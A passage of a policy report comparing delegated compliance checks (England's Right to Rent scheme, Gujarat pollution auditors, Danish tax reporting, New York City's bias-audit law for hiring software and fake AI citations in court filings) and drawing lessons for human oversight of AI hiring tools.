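In England, private landlords must check that new tenants have the right to rent, which people without lawful immigration status generally lack. According to *Right to Rent scheme* (Banerjee, Green and Scanlon, 2023), an evaluation for the Home Office, landlords must check again later if a tenant's permission to stay is temporary. Landlords can face a civil penalty if they let a home to someone without the right to rent and have not done the check correctly. The scheme began in Birmingham and four neighbouring areas in December 2014 and covered the rest of England from February 2016. It does not operate in Wales.

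The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity that campaigns against the scheme, tested landlords for its report *Passport Please* (2017) by sending them enquiries from invented applicants who differed in ethnicity, nationality and documents. It found no clear sign that ethnicity mattered among British applicants with passports. Among those without passports, ethnic minority applicants did worse than white applicants, and landlords ignored or turned down 58% of the ethnic minority applicants' enquiries. JCWI also sent 150 enquiries from applicants who needed the landlord to confirm their status with the Home Office. Landlords left 85% unanswered, and only 12% led to a reply that might invite a call or viewing.

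The Home Office's phase-two evaluation ran from 2019 to 2021. Its mystery shoppers contacted landlords and letting agents in England and Wales 2,408 times and received 1,976 replies. Banerjee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by ethnicity or nationality in whether shoppers were told that properties were available. They concluded that there was no significant evidence that the scheme had led to systematic discrimination.

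Landlords and agents were significantly less likely to send property details to mystery shoppers from ethnic minorities, though nothing linked this to the scheme. The disadvantage was larger in England than in Wales, as one would expect if the scheme caused it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### What each test could detect

| Test | Where it stopped | Comparison that might isolate the law's effect |
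|---|---|---|
| GAO (jobs) | Job offer | None |
| JCWI (homes) | First reply | Applicants with and without a British passport |
| Banerjee and colleagues (homes) | News or details of available properties | England and Wales |

The Home Office evaluation has the best comparison, because Welsh landlords do not have to do the checks. Prejudice unrelated to the scheme should appear in both countries, so the scheme's effect is any extra disadvantage that minority renters face in England. But estimating a difference between two differences takes a lot of data. Suppose the 1,976 answered approaches had been split equally among four groups, white and minority shoppers in England and in Wales, and about 61% had succeeded, as in the actual study. If the approaches were independent, the margin of error for the scheme's effect would be almost 9 percentage points, and the test would have an 80% chance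 of detecting an effect of about 12 points. Matching shoppers in pairs could reduce the margin of error, while uneven groups would increase it. The evaluation is therefore good evidence against a very large effect at first contact, but it could easily have missed a five-point effect.

The test also stopped early, because the pandemic and the market research industry's code of conduct prevented shoppers from pursuing a tenancy to the end. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledged that only a test that continued to the offer of a tenancy could fully measure the scheme's impact, but they believed the results would have been similar. GAO's audit gives reason to doubt this. The gap between its two groups of testers was 5% once they had filled in an application and 52% in job offers. If GAO had stopped at applications, it might have reported that employers treated both groups about equally. Landlords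 usually check documents near the end of the letting process, so an effect of the checks could well appear late too.

JCWI's test also ended at the first reply, so it did not measure who got a home. It had no comparison outside England, and landlords may have ignored applicants without passports before the scheme existed. The 85% figure is hard to interpret alone because landlords ignore many enquiries, whoever sends them. Its strongest evidence is that, among British applicants, ethnic minorities were at a disadvantage only when they had no passport. General prejudice should also affect those with passports. But a landlord worried about the check has little to fear from an applicant with a British passport, and may judge one without a passport by name or accent.

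Each organisation also had an interest in the result. JCWI was preparing to challenge the scheme, and the Home Office runs it. The researchers the Home Office hired were independent and reported findings that did not help their client, which makes distortion less likely. However, they were not free to extend the test to the signing of a lease.

### The scheme in court

JCWI took the government to court, and in March 2019 the High Court ruled that the scheme was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The judge found that the scheme gave prejudiced landlords an opportunity to discriminate and also led other landlords to discriminate when they otherwise would not have. Official guidance had not prevented this.

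The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2020. It accepted that the scheme caused some landlords to discriminate, though it thought the problem was smaller than the High Court had suggested. But it held that the scheme was justified because Parliament was pursuing a legitimate aim and landlords could comply without discriminating. Victims could still sue individual landlords under equality law.

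Neither court had the phase-two results, which the Home Office published in 2023. Those results do not contradict the finding that some landlords discriminated. A test of this size may miss some discrimination caused by a scheme, even when several kinds of evidence persuade a court that it exists.

The appeal ruling matters for other delegated duties because it places most of the responsibility on the private checker. A government can lawfully impose a duty that it knows will lead some checkers to over-restrict, if the benefits are large enough and the law forbids the over-restriction. A tenant whose email got no reply will find it very hard to use that law. In January 2021, Home Office researchers surveyed 300 landlords, and 9% said the scheme had led to discrimination. Most of that 9% could not give a specific example.

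### British penalties now

British employers have to check that new staff have the right to work. As in the United States, following the procedure gives the employer a defence. An employer that carries out the prescribed check correctly before the job starts has a "statutory excuse" against a civil penalty if the worker turns out to have no permission. For British and Irish citizens, employers can inspect a passport or use a certified identity service. Many migrants now have only a digital status, and they give the employer a code to check on a government website. The employer doesn't have to judge whether an unfamiliar document is genuine, but must still compare the photograph with the person.

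In February 2024 the government raised the maximum civil penalty for employers from £15,000 to £45,000 per worker for a first breach, and from £20,000 to £60,000 for repeated breaches. Knowingly employing someone without permission to work is a crime. Employers who discriminate to avoid the risk of penalties can face a claim in an employment tribunal, which can award unlimited compensation. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 provides for extending the checks beyond ordinary employees, for example to couriers who work through delivery apps.

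Penalties for landlords rose even more steeply at the same time. The maximum for a first breach went from £1,000 to £10,000 per occupier, or £5,000 for a lodger. The phase-two shoppers therefore tested landlords who faced a tenth of the current maximum penalty.

The effect of that change depends on how many people want the flat. Suppose a landlord is unsure of doing the check correctly and expects a 2% chance of the maximum penalty if the tenant has no right to rent. The expected penalty, M, has risen from £20 to £200. If refusing an applicant costs the landlord £250 in lost rent, then under the formula the landlord refuses when the chance that the applicant lacks the right to rent is above 93% with the old penalty and 56% with the new one. If another applicant is waiting and a refusal costs only £5, the thresholds fall to 20% and 2.4%. These numbers are invented, apart from the penalties,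 but they show why a landlord with many applicants could refuse people on very slight doubts. Similarly, an employer with 400 applicants for one job loses little by rejecting a good one.

### Easy checks and hard judgements

In the 2021 survey, 83% of landlords felt confident checking a British passport, but only 39% felt confident checking an identity card from Switzerland or the European Economic Area. The landlord's legal duty is the same in both cases, but a passport takes a minute to check, while an unfamiliar card requires a judgement. Some landlords avoid such judgements, and 14% said they would not let a home even to a British citizen who had no passport.

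When a check is easy, the checker has no reason to guess someone's immigration status from their name or accent, but anyone can learn what the checker will look for. A worker in Omaha needed only a real person's name, date of birth and Social Security number to pass, and the employer could follow every step correctly without finding anything wrong. The errors are mostly false negatives, in which people who should fail the check pass it.

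When the checker has to judge a person, a cheat has no fixed list to prepare for, which is why American regulators left "suspicious" vague for banks. But an employer or landlord who cannot tell whether someone is telling the truth may go by how foreign the person seems, and the resulting errors harm honest people who also seem foreign. GAO gave three likely reasons why employers had discriminated: they did not understand the law, they were unsure how to tell who was eligible, and they knew that many documents were counterfeit. About 78% of employers wanted a simpler or better system.

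Even when the check is easy, employers can still have reasons to avoid some people. E-Verify's rules forbid employers from running the check before hiring someone, because an applicant with a mismatch might lose the job without ever learning of the mismatch. In E-Verify's 2010 survey of employers, 9% said they still ran the check before hiring. Those employers used it to avoid the effort of sorting out mismatches.

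The person overseeing a ranking tool will have both kinds of task. They can easily check that the software has read every page of a CV, and an employer can require this for every applicant, but they will find it hard to judge whether the software has undervalued a nursing degree from Manila. An overseer who fears blame might send every foreign degree for a slow manual review, and the employer might fill the post before it is finished. The employer could avoid this by giving the overseer a reliable source on what foreign degrees are worth and keeping the post open until the review is done.

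## Delegated checks that worked: pollution auditors in Gujarat and tax reporting in Denmark

Some private checkers do report accurately. In Gujarat, India, pollution auditors became far more honest after researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their measurements. In Denmark, people evade almost no tax on the income that employers and banks report for them.

### How Gujarat's factories chose their auditors

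The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought official inspections were failing, ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes strict formal rules for the scheme. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports and close plants that did not file a report.

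But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could look for one who would write a favourable report, and auditors known to be lenient got more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements and making up the numbers. The board thought the reports were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

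The invented numbers had a pattern. The limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Duflo and colleagues hired independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants under the ordinary audit system.

| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
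| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

A reading slightly below the limit makes a plant appear compliant without making it look suspiciously clean. The independent measurements do not cluster below the limit, as they would if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass or the board had set the limit to suit them. Auditors even reported narrow compliance at some very clean plants, perhaps because reporting an ordinary-looking number costs less than properly documenting a low one.

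### The trial

The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that the researchers found to be subject to these audits. They randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
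- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings. A back-check is an independent repeat of a check, made to see whether the first checker did the work and reported truthfully. The colleges never competed for these plants' business.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged these differences separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. Readings that matched exactly gave a score of zero, but an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could also score well because the errors could cancel out. The most accurate half of auditors by this measure received 52,500 rupees per audit,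 the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

| Outcome | Old system | Effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | −23 percentage points |
| Auditors' readings compared with back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | +0.21 standard deviations |
| Actual pollution, about six months after the last audits | | −0.21 standard deviations |
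| Readings truly within the limit at that time | 57% | +3 percentage points, not statistically significant |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but 39% of auditors' particulate readings at the reformed plants were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one, so a shortage of capable auditors does not fully explain the old system's problem. The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers have competence and training would not have solved it, because these auditors already had both.

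The reform did not lead Gujarat auditors to exaggerate pollution to protect themselves, either. On average, auditors at the reformed plants still reported slightly less pollution than the back-checks found. Unlike a bank that files a needless report, an auditor could lose pay for reporting too much pollution as well as too little.

The plants responded by polluting less, mainly in their waste water. The estimated change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalized after an honest report. The board issued a closure notice or disconnected the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found readings of more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where plants were less than 50% over it. This may be why the proportion of readings within the limit hardly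 changed.

The average reduction also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial shows that the package of changes worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every reformed plant got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately.

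The evidence on accuracy pay, which began a year after the other changes, is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been declining, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to ordinary plants just as the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but it started everywhere at once, so another change at the same time could be responsible. Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. After engineers began back-checking ordinary plants late in the second year, auditors reported more accurately at these plants if one of their ordinary clients had recently been back-checked.

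The higher fee probably did little by itself. If extra income made auditors more conscientious, audit firms working under both systems would have been equally honest in both. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the money and take no samples. If plants choose their auditors, auditors can profit from leniency even with back-checks. These arguments are convincing, but the trial did not test them.

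The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors. The reform did not make more plants submit audits, and each year about 30% of the plants under the reform submitted none. Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

India has since adopted part of the design nationally. Under rules from August 2025, auditors are assigned projects at random, according to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things. If an official's findings conflict with the auditor's, the official's prevail, and the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. Rathore (2025), in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, lists project owners among those who may give auditors assignments, which could again make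 auditors dependent on the firms they audit. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that, besides random assignment, the scheme will need pooled fees, rotation and repeat audits. The government put the National Productivity Council, a public body, in charge in March 2026, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. As of late May, the council had not released application forms for auditors, so the scheme has no results yet to compare with the trial's.

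### Danish employers and banks report income

Danish employers tell the tax authority what they pay each employee, and banks tell it how much interest each customer earns, a system called third-party reporting. The authority enters these figures on a tax return and sends it to the taxpayer, who adds any income that nobody else has reported. If a nurse deleted a tenth of a hospital salary from the return, a computer could immediately spot the mismatch with the hospital's report, but there is no such report to check against when a plumber leaves out a cash job.

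*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but a great deal on income that people reported themselves (0.3% and 37%, according to a 2010 draft of the paper). Third parties reported 95% of all income, so overall evasion was about 2%. Audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income the next year, but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

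The random letters and audits are good evidence that people declare more when they expect someone to check. The gap between 0.3% and 37% is harder to interpret because people choose their jobs, and it may partly reflect a preference for self-employment among those more willing to cheat. But differences in honesty alone would not explain why a letter changed what people declared. Kleven and colleagues favour the explanation that most Danes are unable to cheat because someone else has already reported most of their income.

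The 0.3% rate applies only to income that a third party reported. If a builder pays a labourer in cash and neither records it, the tax authority has no report to compare with the labourer's return. A hospital has little reason to make such a deal, because it would have to hide the payment from its own payroll staff, and any dismissed employee could reveal it. A builder and a labourer can keep the secret much more easily.

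Third-party reporting also has less effect when taxpayers can adjust another figure that nobody else reports. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them they had declared less revenue than third-party records suggested. The firms declared more revenue, but for every extra dollar they also declared 96 cents more in costs. The revenue figures became more accurate, but the authority collected hardly any more tax.

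### Why these checks succeeded

The two cases have several features in common, which an employer's oversight of a ranking tool has only in part.

| Feature | Gujarat after the reform | Denmark | Overseer of a ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable fact | Pollutant concentration | Wages or interest paid | Partly: dates and grades, but not an applicant's merit |
| An independent second measurement | Back-checks | The employer's report against the employee's return | Possible, but Article 26 does not require it |
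| Little gain from lying | Flat fee, later a bonus for accuracy | Most employers gain little by hiding wages | Approving everything saves time and avoids conflict |
| A checker who does not depend on the checked | Random assignment and pooled pay | The employer does not work for the employee | The overseer works for the company that profits from the tool |

Two successes cannot prove that all of these features are necessary, and E-Verify shows that having some of them is not enough. Much like the Danish system, it compares what a person reports with independent records, but a second measurement helps only if it measures the right thing. E-Verify's records can confirm that an identity is eligible for work without showing that it belongs to the worker, so workers with borrowed identities pass.

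### What an AI deployer could copy

Back-checks are the easiest part to copy, because a log of decisions preserves the material to check. An outside recruiter could reread a random sample of applications without seeing the software's ranking or the overseer's decision. The recruiter would have more time than the engineers in Gujarat, who had to return within days because emissions, unlike applications, change.

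Judging an applicant is much less exact than measuring soot, and two competent recruiters may honestly disagree. If a back-checker sampled 200 rankings approved by each overseer from the table in the first section, about 7 of the careful overseer's approvals would be wrong, against 20 of the rubber-stamper's. A perfect back-checker would see nearly a threefold difference. A back-checker who misjudges one ranking in ten would object to about 25 of the careful overseer's approvals and 36 of the rubber-stamper's, and about 19 of those 25 objections would be the back-checker's own mistakes. The two overseers would still look different over a large sample, but it would be unfair to cut anyone's pay over a handful of disagreements. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer.

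Some of what an overseer checks is a matter of fact, as a wage is. If software reads payslips for a lender, anyone with the payslips can later confirm whether it mistook 13,000 for 31,000. Back-checks should work well for such tasks, and paying overseers for accuracy might too. But a regulator who saw a good score on the factual checks could be wrongly reassured about the overseer's judgements, which nobody had measured.

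A regulator can also check whether overseers spend enough time on each decision. Too little time is a warning sign, like an audit price that doesn't cover the laboratory fees. A supervisor who approves three hundred rankings in a four-hour morning spends an average of 48 seconds on each, which is too short to read most applications properly. The log may already contain the times. Checking them can expose reviews that were too quick to be real, but an overseer who spends five minutes on each application may still be approving everything.

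Independence is harder to copy because the overseer will usually have to be an employee. An outsider assigned at random would not know the warehouse or have the authority to stop its software. Back-checkers don't need that authority, so they can be outsiders. For hiring software, a regulator could collect a fee from every deployer and use the pool to pay recruiters, assigned at random, to do the back-checks. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but employers pay for them.

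Under the Danish approach, a regulator would get the figures from someone other than the deployer. A provider that hosts the ranking tool could send the regulator the number of rankings, the number of overrides and the time spent on each. An employer that claimed to review rejected applications every week would then find it hard to invent the reviews. But the provider wants the employer to renew its contract, so it has some motive to please the employer, as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system. Employers might also respond as the Ecuadorian firms did, by improving only the figures that the provider reports. For example, an overseer could leave each application open on the screen for five minutes while doing something else.

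Regulators would also have to act on accurate figures. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the board could cut off their electricity and often did. The board seldom imposed severe penalties on plants slightly over the limit, and those plants hardly changed. If AI regulators fined only the worst failures, an employer whose software wrongly rejected a few good applicants each month would have little reason to improve it, even if somebody counted those errors honestly.

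## New York City's bias-audit law for employers using hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The law has a limited enforcement record, whereas the EU's duties for deployers have been delayed.

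The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers must have the software audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least 10 business days before using it. The employer is responsible even if it bought the software from a vendor, though the vendor may arrange the audit. Employers with the same tool can share one audit if each has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

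Local Law 144 does not require anyone to review the software's decisions. An employer could let the tool reject hundreds of applications that nobody has read and still comply fully by posting an audit and a notice. The law requires employers to monitor the tool's overall results and disclose them, whereas the EU requires the deployer to put a competent person in charge.

The law, as published on intro.nyc, caps fines at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation. The penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York sets fines of $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. Under that schedule, an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe $43,725.

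### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The auditor looks for differences between groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. For software that selects applicants, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If the software gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool shortlists 175 of 400 applicants:

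| Group | Applied | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

The tool shortlists 45% of men and 42.5% of women, a ratio of 0.94. The ratio by race is also 0.94. The rule requires auditors to calculate ratios by sex, by race and for each combination of sex and race, and here only the last calculation shows how low the shortlisting rate is for Black women.

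Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of DCWP's worked examples, which uses a "culture fit" score, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the software without breaching this law, though it might be breaching others. A ratio can also depend on very few people. The example includes 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If a fourth had, their ratio would have been 0.44.

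Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the audits Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

Software can have a good ratio and still choose applicants badly. A tool that shortlisted applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but its d′, the sensitivity index from the first section, would be zero.

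### Students search 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues drew most of the sample from employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They found two more audits by checking the students' findings and writing to the employers.

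Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The count of notices is probably too low, because employers may send them by email and the students did not apply for any jobs. The students may also have missed some audits, even though they clicked through an average of 19 pages when looking for one. However, few applicants will benefit from an audit that a trained student cannot find in half an hour.

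Nearly all the posted results were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who worked for audit providers said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit that contained ratios below 0.8. The tools with posted results may have been fair, but employers could also create a false impression by publishing only the good audits, even if those audits were honest, much as Gujarat's auditors did by inventing readings that made dirty plants look clean.

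Employers have a reason to hide a bad audit, because a bad ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year and suggest that a discrimination case could cost much more. But the federal case they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, settled for $365,000. Hiding a bad audit therefore makes financial sense mainly if the employer does not expect a city fine.

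### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP considers this test met only when an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's.

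An employer might combine a software score with a skills test and a recruiter's opinion. If the weights are 40%, 30% and 30%, the law applies because the score counts most. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 33% and raises the recruiter's to 37%, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same. Few recruiters use explicit weights, so an outsider would find it hard to prove which criterion counted most. Under the EU's draft guidance, by contrast, adding a person to the process does not change a tool's classification.

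Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may have no such software, may have decided that its software is exempt, or may be hiding a bad audit. Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 had posted audits, so the compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used covered software, to 100%, if only those 14 did.

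Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but the researchers could not check. One employer in the sample posted an audit beneath a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city agency

The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that the agency's system was ineffective. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the independence of the auditors, and public posting, according to Timko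 and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The 32 companies were not typical, because they came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published audits. DCWP was therefore checking only employers that had at least tried to comply. The 17 problems are only potential breaches, and DCWP declined to investigate all of them fully, so the number of actual breaches is unknown.

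DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other breaches, and it received only two in the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

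Misrouted calls alone cannot explain the shortage of complaints. Even if the hotline lost three complaints in four, the two recorded complaints would imply only about eight attempts in two years, very few for a city the size of New York. A likelier explanation is that applicants don't know enough to complain. DCWP asks them to give the name and type of the software and explain the suspected violation, but an applicant who received no notice may not know that the employer used any software. Complaints are therefore least likely against the employers that disclose least.

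### DCWP's response and its new commissioner

DCWP was poorly equipped for this work. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to fill the gap, and was taking an "education-first approach". The city's technology office could have supplied some expertise, but DLA Piper reports that DCWP did not consult that office when deciding on potential violations or use its own enforcement workbook.

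According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better reviews of bias audits, more use of outside expertise, and interviews and software demonstrations during investigations. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had this power.

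DCWP also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is not very reassuring, because an employer that hides its use of hiring software leaves little evidence, and DCWP had declined to look for more.

In January 2026 a new mayor took office, and Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official known for aggressive enforcement, became DCWP's commissioner. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the agency's cases up to April, which concerned matters such as couriers' pay and illegal employment agency fees. None was brought under Local Law 144. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that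 DCWP had more money and staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list the hiring tools they use. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December.

The 2023 rule is still in force, but DCWP's public web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, now lists the failures people can report and links to an online form. In May a council member proposed an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

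### Little sign that employers gave up the software

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs, to comply with the law. There is little other direct evidence that the law led employers to stop or limit their use of hiring software. Some employers posted statements that they did not use it or did not rely on it alone, but this may have been true before the law. The employer that took down its audit may have stopped using the software, or only stopped publishing the results.

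Employers may not have needed to give up the software, because they can avoid the law more easily by keeping the ranking tool and deciding that the recruiter's opinion counts for more. A bank cannot exempt money transmitters from money-laundering law in this way, so it closes their accounts. If recruiters then rely less on the ranking, the New York law has produced some human judgement without requiring it, but if only the written policy changes, applicants gain nothing. The city could not tell which had happened without examining how the employer makes its decisions.

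### Whether the duty failed or nobody enforced it

The Comptroller's findings support the view that the law has never had a fair test. The agency received two complaints and reviewed only companies that had already published their audits, so employers had little to fear from it. We therefore cannot infer from the low numbers from 2023 what the duty would achieve under serious enforcement.

But the students searched only four months after enforcement began, before employers could know how little DCWP would do to enforce the law. Most of the employers that answered the survey said the law did not cover them. Few would admit to breaking it, and the rule makes their answer easy to give and hard to disprove. An agency with more staff could catch employers that hide bad audits or have never heard of the law. It would have more trouble with those that claim to give the software's score less weight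 than another criterion, because it would have to investigate each employer's decisions. Even an employer that complied fully could keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.33.

Weak enforcement may explain many of the missing audits, but more enforcement alone would not fix these problems. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, which would make it harder for employers to exempt themselves. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio and a public repository where applicants could find the audits.

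Illinois and Connecticut have chosen different remedies. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits using AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. The law targets discriminatory results, which New York's law only requires employers to publish. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires only notices, not audits. It covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers there may also dispute whether it applies to them.

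DCWP could learn how much these arguments matter by asking a random sample of employers what software they use and having them demonstrate how it affects a hiring decision. It has already agreed to use interviews and demonstrations in investigations. If the sample included employers that have posted nothing, the city would get its first estimate of how many employers the law covers and how many of those are ignoring it.

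## Lawyers, insurers' doctors and hospitals who must check machine output

Lawyers, doctors employed by health insurers, and hospitals all have to check software output, with very different results so far. Those results depend largely on how much work a check takes, who else can find a missed error, and who benefits when checks are careless. For example, a judge can look up any case that a lawyer cites, whereas a job applicant in New York can rarely tell that software misjudged them.

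### Invented citations in court

In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge needed no new law. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, explains that Rule 11 of the federal court rules makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whichever tool produced it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of similar cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, meaning plausible but false AI output, usually a fake citation. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

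Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted in mid-October. Another 587 entries concerned lawyers. The annual number of lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Numbers elsewhere are smaller. Journalists who searched published judgments found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

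The usual penalty is modest. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, or about 20%. Vaquill found monetary amounts in 158 of the 587 cases, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, including the other side's legal fees. Penalties can be much more severe. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations.

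Courts often base the penalty on how the lawyer responds when someone finds the error. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In the $110,204 case, the court accused the lawyers of a cover-up because they had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. This gives lawyers who discover a mistake a reason to report it.

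### Why the count says little about sanctions

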